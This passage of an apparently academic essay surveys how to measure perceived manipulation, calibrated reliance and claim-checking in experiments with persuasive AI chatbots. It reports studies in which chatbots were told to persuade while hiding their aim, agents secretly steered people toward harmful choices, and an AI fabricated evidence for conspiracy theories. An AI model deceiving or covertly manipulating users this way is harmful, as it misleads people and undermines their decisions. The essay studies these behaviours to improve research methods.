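Perceived *sycophancy* is the impression that an AI agrees with or flatters its user too much. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, measure it with six items, such as "This AI assistant seemed to be siding with me just to please me." They designed the scale for AI and tested it on 1,003 people, who read AI replies to descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life. The replies had five levels, from critical to gushing, and scores rose as the replies became more gushing. The scale's alpha was 0.94. However, participants didn't chat with an AI themselves.

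A chatbot can manipulate people without agreeing with them, so the covert chatbot in the public goods game could easily get a low sycophancy score. An honest AI could get a fairly high score by agreeing with users who are right, since one of the items is whether the response matched the user's point of view.

### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether people respond differently to a persuasive chatbot when they know more about it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but this requirement does not cover what the system is trying to achieve.

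In the last week of July, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on the model GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot had instructions to argue for a particular position with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds, as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

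- *No label*: participants saw an ordinary chat window.
- *AI label*: participants first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which they couldn't skip for ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the chat.
- *AI label and intent disclosure*: the card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to conceal its aim.

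The server received no information about which group each participant was in, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it. In the table, the scores for manipulation, persuasion knowledge, counterarguing and anger are model estimates for someone who started out neutral on the policy (50 out of 100).

| Outcome | No label | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
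| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Felt deception (1–7) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label alone had effects on attitudes and perceived manipulation that fell within margins the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. Adding the intent disclosure roughly halved the attitude change, with an estimated reduction on each of the 60 issues.

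Compared with the label alone, the intent disclosure raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.83), persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points and the feeling of being deceived by 0.28 points. Participants also felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

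Anger was 0.13 points higher than with the label alone, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.27, so a small rise is possible but not clearly established. Participants did argue back more in their heads. Reactance combines anger and counterarguing when people feel their freedom is threatened, so this is an incomplete case of it.

Participants in the intent-disclosure group also argued back more in the chat. The researchers searched messages for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I doubt", and found at least one in 15.5% of this group's conversations, about twice the share in the other groups. People who used such phrases scored almost a full point higher on the counterarguing questions, so the two measures support each other. The intent-disclosure group had more chances to disagree because they wrote slightly more messages (3.4 on average, against 3.0 with no label), but this is hardly enough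 to explain a doubling. A phrase search also misses people who disagree indirectly.

The intent disclosure combined the stated aim, a description of the method and the order to conceal, so the results can't show which had the most effect. The researchers had also picked issues on which AI persuasion was already known to work well. They required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, whereas outside an experiment some people would leave after reading such a disclosure card.

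### What the manipulation score tracked

The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups, and its behaviour hardly varied. It made about two checkable claims per message in each group, and automated fact-checking rated between 95.2% and 96.3% of them accurate. Perceived manipulation was more than half a point higher among the people who had read the instructions, so the score reflected what participants knew about the chatbot rather than differences in its behaviour.

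The result looks even stranger given the philosophical definitions, because none of the four accounts implies that disclosure made the chatbot more manipulative. On Susser and colleagues' view, manipulation has to be hidden, so the chatbot manipulated the informed group least, yet that group gave it the highest score. On Klenk's view, manipulation depends on how the manipulator chooses a method, which was the same throughout, so the score shouldn't have changed.

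Plausibly, only the informed participants could judge whether they had been manipulated, and their score is the accurate one. If so, the scores in the other two groups reflected ignorance. But the card may also have suggested an answer, since people who have just read that a chatbot must change their opinion and hide the fact can easily guess what researchers expect them to say about manipulation. Even so, their average was 3.2, below the scale's midpoint of 4. On the whole, people who knew about the concealment still leaned against calling it manipulation, which fits what Muir and colleagues found about covertness.

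The AI label probably had so little effect because it told participants nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. But an earlier experiment suggests that a label can have little effect even when it does tell people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a written policy message and told them that an expert AI model had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label was new information for many people, and nearly everyone believed it. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Learning that someone has instructed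 a machine to change your mind, and to hide it, evidently weakens its argument, but knowing only that a machine produced the argument doesn't seem to weaken it much, at least when the label calls the machine an expert.

### From a low score to "no manipulation"

A company that wanted to show its chatbot was safe could point out that people who saw no label gave it only 2.6 out of 7 for manipulation. Its argument would run like this:

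1. If the chatbot had manipulated participants, they would have noticed what it was doing.
2. If they had noticed, they would have considered it manipulation.
3. If they had considered it manipulation, they would have reported it.
4. They did not report manipulation.
5. Therefore, the chatbot did not manipulate them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but every premise is doubtful.

People often don't notice when an AI is manipulating them. Covert manipulation is meant to escape notice, so assuming that people would notice it excludes the cases that matter most. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, two of the agents were secretly steering people towards harmful choices, yet between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to them considered them helpful. For the agent that was trying to help, the figure was 98% in the financial scenarios and 87% in the emotional ones.

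Those who do notice may not consider it manipulation, as the 3.2 among informed participants suggests. They may also judge machines more charitably than humans. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people inferred weaker ulterior motives from an AI agent than from a human one, even when the researchers had tried to make ulterior motives prominent. A second experiment found a similar but marginal difference. If this holds for conversations, an AI persuader could get a lower manipulation score than a human who did the same thing, so researchers could not conclude from the score alone that the AI had behaved better.

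There is less evidence on whether people report the manipulation they recognise. Someone who has just changed their mind or given money away may not want to admit being tricked.

A low average is also not enough to show that participants did not report manipulation. If 80% of participants answer 2 and 20% answer 5, the average is 2.6, even though one in five felt manipulated. Researchers should therefore report the whole distribution of answers, or at least the share above the midpoint.

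### Suspicion of honest persuasion

High scores can also mislead. Berthiaume and colleagues point out that shoppers can perceive manipulation by a seller who isn't manipulating them. One likely cause is disagreement with the message. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, people who started out against the policy felt more manipulated by the chatbot, although it had the same instructions for everyone. Their model implies a gap of 0.94 points between someone who began completely opposed and someone completely in favour, which is larger than the effect of the intent disclosure. Some of the gap may be justified, since the chatbot was trying to move opponents further, but some may come from disliking the conclusion.

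The informed participants moved only half as far in response to claims that were almost all accurate, so suspicion may have led some of them to reject sound evidence along with the sales technique. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that suspicion could also hinder governments and other institutions that want to use chatbots to inform people.

People can also prefer the AI that misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when debunking it.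 Automated fact-checking classed 26.5% of its claims as false when it was promoting the theory and 11.8% when it was debunking it.

Participants rated the promoting AI more highly than the debunking AI. They thought it had given them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a scale from 1 to 10) and stronger arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative and less adversarial (0.83 against 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2). Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, and slightly more among people who had talked to the promoting AI. A second experiment with the standard GPT-4o gave similar ratings, although the difference in trust was no longer significant. Costello and colleagues report a pooled analysis of all four experiments in which the debunking AI scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. They don't reconcile that finding with these results or with their abstract.

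They suggest that the promoting AI did well because participants had picked theories they found partly credible. The debunking AI had to challenge their judgement, while the promoting AI affirmed it. If so, a rating of how collaborative an AI is may partly measure how much the AI agrees with the user.

Participants did not rate the two AIs significantly differently on bias in either experiment. In a sense they were right, because both AIs argued for only one side and were allowed to make things up. But the bias question therefore could not distinguish an AI that made many false claims from one that made far fewer. The researchers didn't ask about manipulation, so we don't know whether a direct question would have worked better.

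### Scoring perception as detection

Participants' answers about whether they felt manipulated are much more informative if researchers know who talked to a manipulative chatbot, because each answer can then be treated as an attempt at detection. A *hit* is a report of manipulation from someone who talked to a manipulative chatbot, and a *false alarm* is one from someone who talked to an honest chatbot. On a seven-point scale, researchers should decide before seeing the data which answers count as reports of manipulation, such as those of 5 or higher.

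Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants about ulterior motives, but some mentioned them anyway. In the financial scenarios, 0% of participants did so with the helpful agent, 13.2% with the agent that had a hidden objective and 28.9% with the agent that also had a list of psychological tactics. So there were no false alarms, but most people missed the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios the shares were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, and the differences could easily be due to chance. A direct question would probably have produced more hits and more false alarms.

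The list of tactics more than doubled the rate of suspicion in the financial scenarios, though in groups of about 40 people that was roughly 11 suspicious participants instead of 5. But the tactics did not lead more people to switch to a harmful option. People may notice methods that sound manipulative more readily than methods that work.

A standard way to combine hits and false alarms comes from signal detection theory:

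*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, *d′* is 0 and people can't tell the two chatbots apart.

Suppose that 60% of players in the public goods game report manipulation by the covert chatbot, and 40% report it by an honest one. Then *d′* is 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. Now suppose the researchers add a general warning about AI manipulation, and the two figures rise to 80% and 63%. Players have become more willing to report manipulation, which raises the hit rate by 20 points, but they are no better at recognising it, because *d′* is 0.84 − 0.33, still about 0.5.

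Researchers can avoid relying on a single cut-off by calculating how often a randomly chosen player who met the covert chatbot gives a higher manipulation rating than a randomly chosen player who met the honest one, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means no detection. When each participant meets only one chatbot, either statistic describes the group and can't show how perceptive any individual is. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes a design that could show this, because each of its 120 participants completed twelve tasks, some with manipulative AI responses and some with comparable neutral ones. However, a few clumsy attempts early on may put people on their guard for the remaining tasks.

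All of this requires a group that talks to an honest chatbot. In the experiment on warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, both groups talked to the same manipulative agent, and only one saw annotations pointing out the agent's tactics. Manipulation ratings from this design can show hits but not false alarms, so a warning that made people distrust everything would look like a success. The PUPPET experiment is better suited to scoring detection because some of its assistants had no hidden aim. Shen and colleagues also define manipulation as a hidden incentive, which makes clear which answers are correct.

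Researchers must also vary the chatbot's honesty separately from what participants know about its aim. In the public goods game, only the open chatbot discloses its aim. Since disclosure raises perceived manipulation, players might well give the open chatbot the higher manipulation score, which would make *d′* negative. A fairer test would use one chatbot that makes accurate, balanced claims and one that invents promises, and tell half of each chatbot's players beforehand that it has instructions to raise contributions. Researchers would then calculate *d′* separately for informed and uninformed players. If disclosure helps people recognise manipulation, *d′* will be higher among informed players. If it only makes them more suspicious, hits and false alarms will rise together.

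## Measuring reliance that tracks the truth

Players may act on what a chatbot tells them even when they recognise that it is manipulating them, or ignore it when they suspect nothing. So researchers also need to measure what people accept and whether it is true. The aim is *calibrated reliance*, which means accepting what the AI says when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Most methods for measuring this come from experiments in which an AI advises people on questions with a correct answer, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or a hotel review is fake. Persuasion experiments often use questions without a correct answer, so the methods need some adapting.

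### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an AI will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is what a person does with the AI's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best. Someone else may generally trust an adviser but reject a particular suggestion.

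In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement on one occasion, from overdependence, a habit of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A person who consults a chatbot about every email may catch all its mistakes, while a first-time user may believe a quotation it invented.

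Questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

A different problem with dependence scales is that they measure something an experiment can hardly change. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item scale developed with 526 British users of language models. Six items measure *instrumental dependency*, which is relying on the model for decisions and mental work. The other six measure *relationship dependency*, which is treating it as a companion or a sentient being. An earlier questionnaire, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, adapts the diagnostic criteria for gaming disorder,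 such as withdrawal and loss of control. Yankouskaya and colleagues avoid that approach because people can depend on a language model without anything being wrong.

The LLM-D12 items are about the model a person uses most, so the score reflects habits from before the experiment, which a nine-minute conversation is unlikely to change. The score also doesn't measure whether the AI was right, so a person who depends on an accurate model can score the same as one who depends on a misleading one. The scale is more useful when given before the experiment, to test whether dependent people are worse at rejecting false claims, or when given repeatedly in a study that lasts for months.

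### First answer, advice, final answer

The usual way to measure reliance is the *judge-advisor procedure*. A participant, the "judge", gives a first answer, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone followed the advice or already agreed with it.

When answers are numbers, researchers calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

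*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which someone first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight they gave it is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Average weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, which fits the finding in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's.

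The formula fails in several situations. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so a person gets no score even if the advice made them much more confident. If the two are very close, small changes produce extreme weights. Someone who moves from 162 to 165 after receiving the advice 163 has a weight of 3. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles these cases by dropping rounds in which the first answer and the advice are less than five units apart, and by setting any remaining weight below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. It also reports how the results change under other rules, which is good practice because the choices are arbitrary. In persuasion research, though, setting negative weights to 0 would make a participant who got angry and moved away from the chatbot's position look the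 same as one who wasn't interested.

The same average weight can also result from different behavior. Himmelstein and Budescu argue that people first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that a quarter of people adopted it and the rest declined it.

A persuasive chatbot usually argues for a position without recommending a number. Researchers could treat a chatbot that supports a policy as advising 100 on the agreement scale. But then someone who moves from 90 to 95 has a weight of 0.5, while someone who moves from 20 to 50 has a weight of 0.375, despite moving six times as far. Plain attitude change is easier to interpret. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

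### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is accepting advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. A simple count of how often people end up agreeing with correct advice won't measure these well, because many of them would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

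- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

Perfectly calibrated reliance would score 100% on both ratios. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the first ratio and nine the second. The most common measure, used in 16, was the accuracy of people's decisions, which depends both on how well they used the AI and on what they already knew.

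Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 199 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
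| Resisted wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time and correct advice 29.6% of the time, so they were reluctant to switch whatever the AI said. The 71.9% of cases in which they resisted wrong advice therefore don't show that they could recognise it fairly well, as the researchers suggested. The explanations widened the gap between the two rates from about 1.5 points to about 8, which looks like a real if modest improvement, though the rise in switching to correct advice was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Trust hardly differed between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change.

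If people switch to correct advice more often, or resist wrong advice more often, they may just be accepting or rejecting more advice overall. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based ones, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation.

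### Scoring which claims people accept

The signal-detection statistic *d′* can measure how well people tell true claims from false ones, as well as how well they recognise a manipulative chatbot. For claims, accepting a true one counts as a hit, and accepting a false one counts as a false alarm.

Suppose a chatbot makes 14 true claims and 6 false ones, and researchers then ask four participants which of the 20 they believe.

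| Participant | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Judged correctly | *d′* | Corrected *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 14 of 20 | undefined | 0.37 |
| Ben | 7 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 12 (86%) | 1 (17%) | 17 of 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Dev | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 6 of 20 | undefined | −0.37 |

Chloe's *d′* is *z*(0.857) − *z*(0.167), or 1.07 − (−0.97), which is about 2.0. Ben accepts true and false claims at the same rate, so his *d′* is 0. Ana and Dev have no *d′* at first, because *z* is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1.

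The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of claims accepted and 1 to the number of claims made, separately for true and false claims. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests of how well people check an AI's work. Researchers should apply it to everyone, including participants who don't strictly need it, like Ben and Chloe.

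When there are more true claims than false ones, this correction gives a nonzero *d′* to people who believe everything or nothing. Ana, who believed every claim, has corrected rates of 14.5/15 and 6.5/7, which give her a *d′* of 0.37. Dev, who believed none, gets −0.37. A training course that turned people like Ana into people like Dev would therefore seem to damage their judgement, although neither of them distinguished true claims from false ones. One solution is to make the additions proportional to the number of claims of each kind. Adding 0.7 to the number of true claims believed and 1.4 to the total number of true claims, and 0.3 and 0.6 to the same counts for false claims, gives both participants a *d′* of 0.

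Ana relies on the chatbot completely and Dev not at all, and neither is calibrated. Moderate reliance is no better in itself, as Ben shows. Chloe accepts 13 claims in total, but another participant could accept 13 by believing 9 true claims and 4 false ones, and would have a *d′* slightly below 0. Willingness to accept has its own statistic, the *response bias*:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

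A negative value means someone tends to accept claims, and a positive value means they tend to reject them. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also separate the probability of following an AI from the ability to tell when it is right. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions.

The percentage of correct judgements doesn't make this separation. Ana gets 70% because the chatbot is right 70% of the time. Anything that makes people agree more with a mostly accurate AI will raise their percentage. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against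 concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates imply a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also too reluctant to change their minds. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, while participants' final decisions were right in about 52%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

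A single participant's *d′* is very imprecise with so few claims. If Chloe had accepted one more false claim, her *d′* would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.5. Researchers should therefore compare groups rather than individuals. *d′* also depends on how hard the claims are to judge, since almost anyone can reject an absurd falsehood.

### When the question has no correct answer

Whether a tax should rise depends partly on what people value. How many tokens a player should put into the shared fund also depends on values, as well as on what the player expects the others to do. On such questions, nobody begins "wrong" in the sense that Schemmer's ratios require. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect on these questions and may matter more. The deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues use provide a standard for how opinions should shift on average, but they don't show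 whether any individual believed the right things.

Researchers can still score the factual claims inside the argument. In the public goods game, the claim that each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it is true, and the claim that the other three players have promised 18 tokens each is false. After the conversation, researchers could ask players how likely each claim is to be true. They would also need ratings from people who hadn't talked to the chatbot, because players may have already known some of the answers.

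This approach misses cases where the chatbot misleads by choosing which facts to mention. A player could judge all the chatbot's claims correctly and still misunderstand the game. Questions about what the chatbot left out, such as what a lone free rider earns, would catch some of these cases. Scoring claims also can't assess influence that involves no factual claim, such as a guilt trip. In a free conversation, the chatbot also makes different claims to different people, so one participant may face falsehoods that are much harder to detect than those another faces.

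Researchers could plant known errors so that the true and false claims differ, on average, only in their truth. They would write a true and a false version of each claim, equally detailed and equally plausible, and randomly choose which version each participant hears. The main disadvantage is a lack of realism. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was about 95% accurate, and people who meet an error in every third claim may become more watchful than they would be in ordinary life. Researchers must also correct the false claims afterwards.

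Another option is to vary the AI's accuracy between groups. One group talks to a chatbot that makes accurate claims, and the other talks to one that makes many false claims. Both chatbots argue for the same position, in the same tone and with messages of the same length. If reliance tracks the truth, the accurate chatbot should change people's opinions more. This test works even on issues that have no correct opinion, and it doesn't need a quiz that might put people on their guard.

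Some evidence already suggests that people would do badly on a measure of whether their reliance tracks the truth. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the AI that promoted conspiracy theories changed beliefs about as much as the one that debunked them, although more than twice as many of its claims were false. The two AIs argued for opposite conclusions, so accuracy wasn't the only difference between them. However, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites research in which strong arguments moved people more than weak ones.

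However, people haven't necessarily reasoned badly if an inaccurate chatbot persuades them as much as an accurate one. The inaccurate chatbot can invent strong evidence, such as a large trial with a clear result, and someone who can't tell that the trial is fictitious has good reason to find it convincing. Planted pairs of claims are a better test because researchers can make the two versions equally strong. Varying accuracy between groups is still useful as a second test because it shows whether any ability to spot false claims carries over to opinions.

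### True beliefs without good grounds

Ana's 14 true beliefs don't show that she is calibrated, because she would have believed the same claims if they had been false. If calibration means responding differently to true and false claims, researchers can observe it only across a set of claims that includes false ones.

If Ana knows that the chatbot is usually right but has no way to spot its errors, believing everything it says is her best policy. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that when an AI's errors follow no recognisable pattern, people should always follow it if it performs better than they do on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. Berger and colleagues' data suggest that this policy can beat poor case-by-case judgement. So Ana's overall level of reliance may be sensible, even though she can't tell the chatbot's true claims from its false ones.

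This defence is much weaker for a persuasive chatbot. A good track record is a reason to believe an adviser whose errors are accidental, but a persuader may choose which falsehoods to tell and tell them where they matter most. The defence also depends on Ana knowing the track record, because if she believed the chatbot for its fluent writing, she was only lucky.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking participants why they accepted particular claims and recording whether they checked those claims. This is especially important for participants who agreed with the chatbot from the start. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so supporters of a policy may accept false arguments for it that opponents would catch.

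### Does training improve judgement or only resistance?

Several experiments show that training people to resist AI persuasion can lower the AI's success rate. But if the training simply makes people less willing to believe any claim, true or false, their *c* (bias toward disbelief) rises while their *d′* (ability to tell true claims from false ones) stays the same.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model going through its training. The 274 participants either completed the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. They then met one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to extract money for no particular reason, and the third recommended hotels while favouring certain "featured" ones. Participants knew they wouldn't lose real money.

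The tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). Success rates fell for all three agents, including the charity agent, and the researchers acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance. Neither self-reported AI literacy nor trust in AI explained the effect.

They also found that, among the people the agents persuaded, those who had taken the tutorial pledged more on average to the charity than the video group ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This result is more encouraging, but it is weak evidence of better judgement because the money was imaginary, few people said yes to the agent with no cause, and the tutorial had already changed who said yes, so the groups were no longer comparable.

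In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short written warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

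Because trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, Orchinik and Rand suggest that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But someone can trust AI in general as much as before and still dismiss everything it says in one conversation, true or false. Say people accept 12 true claims and 4 false ones without a warning, and only 8 claims with one. Their judgement would have improved a lot if all 8 were true, but not at all if 6 were true and 2 were false. Attitude change could fall by half in either case. The experiments didn't measure which claims people accepted, and Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

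Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, come closer to the right test, although their participants judged written claims rather than talking to a chatbot. They gave 749 Americans one of several briefings or none. The full briefing explained persuasion strategies common in misinformation and added that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. Each participant then rated how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims, on a scale from 1 to 7. The main outcome was the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

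The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gain was 0.42 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). The average rating of true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, so the briefing did not make people more cynical. This modest result answers a question about judgement that the other two studies leave open.

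Correcting people's beliefs doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that the conversations they tested gave people no lasting skill at telling true information from false.

To run a similar test on AI persuasion, researchers could randomly assign people to training or no training, and then to an accurate or an inaccurate persuader. Training that improves judgement should reduce the inaccurate persuader's effect by more than the accurate one's. This comparison needs a large sample, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size.

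## Measuring whether people check

Verification means checking an AI's claim against another source before accepting it. It could protect people who are poor at spotting falsehoods unaided. For example, a player who can't tell from a chatbot's wording whether the other three players have each promised 18 tokens could check another source. Researchers don't often measure verification. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as product searches and medical decisions. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification.

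### Checking the claims that need it

*Stated willingness to verify* is what people say about their own checking. *Observed verification* is checking that researchers record as it happens, such as when a participant opens a link. *Targeted verification* is checking the claims that need it, which in most experiments are the false ones.

Targeting matters most because nobody can check everything. The AI that out-argued champion debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Someone who looks up five true claims and misses the one false claim has spent the time and is still misled. A simple index measures targeting:

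checking index = share of false claims checked − share of true claims checked

Suppose again that a chatbot makes 14 true claims and 6 false ones, this time to four people who can look up any of them.

| Participant | False claims checked | True claims checked | Checking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 6 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 0 |
| Femi | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Grace | 5 (83%) | 2 (14%) | 69 points |
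| Hugo | 1 (17%) | 7 (50%) | −33 points |

Hugo checks eight claims and Grace seven, so a simple count would put Hugo slightly ahead, although Grace looks up five times as many false claims as he does. Elif and Femi both score 0 because neither distinguishes between true and false claims, but Elif catches every falsehood if her checks succeed, while Femi catches none. Researchers should therefore report both rates along with the index.

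The index is only informative if a careful person could suspect the false claims. When researchers plant equally plausible true and false versions of a claim, as they should when measuring reliance, people can't tell from the wording which version to look up. Most people's index will then be close to 0, however sensible they are, and the share of false claims they check is more useful. The index also counts all false claims equally. In the public goods game, an invented promise about the other players' contributions matters more than a wrong date, so researchers may want to calculate the index only for claims that could affect the decision.

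### What people say about their checking

Survey estimates of how many people always check AI output vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a qualitative online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

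Two American surveys from May 2025 found far fewer people who always check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked an open question and got 890 usable answers. About 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said "always". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly. Nearly 95% verified some of the time, 39 people never did, and 14 always did.

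The studies differ in their questions as well as their samples. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or consulting an expert. Claiming to "always" check is plausibly easier in a free-text answer than in response to a list of specific actions. Ryser and colleagues also describe participants who contradicted themselves, saying they always verified but admitting that they accepted the AI's summaries uncritically.

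The wording of a question can also encourage people to describe their intentions instead of their habits. The questionnaire in *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents, includes both "I usually verify AI-generated information using external sources" and "If the answer looks reasonable, I usually move on without further verification." Someone could honestly agree with both, and the second is more revealing. In the open-question survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit lets through errors that are hard to spot. A persuasive chatbot's false claims may well be hard to spot, since its instructions reward it for sounding convincing.

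### What logs show

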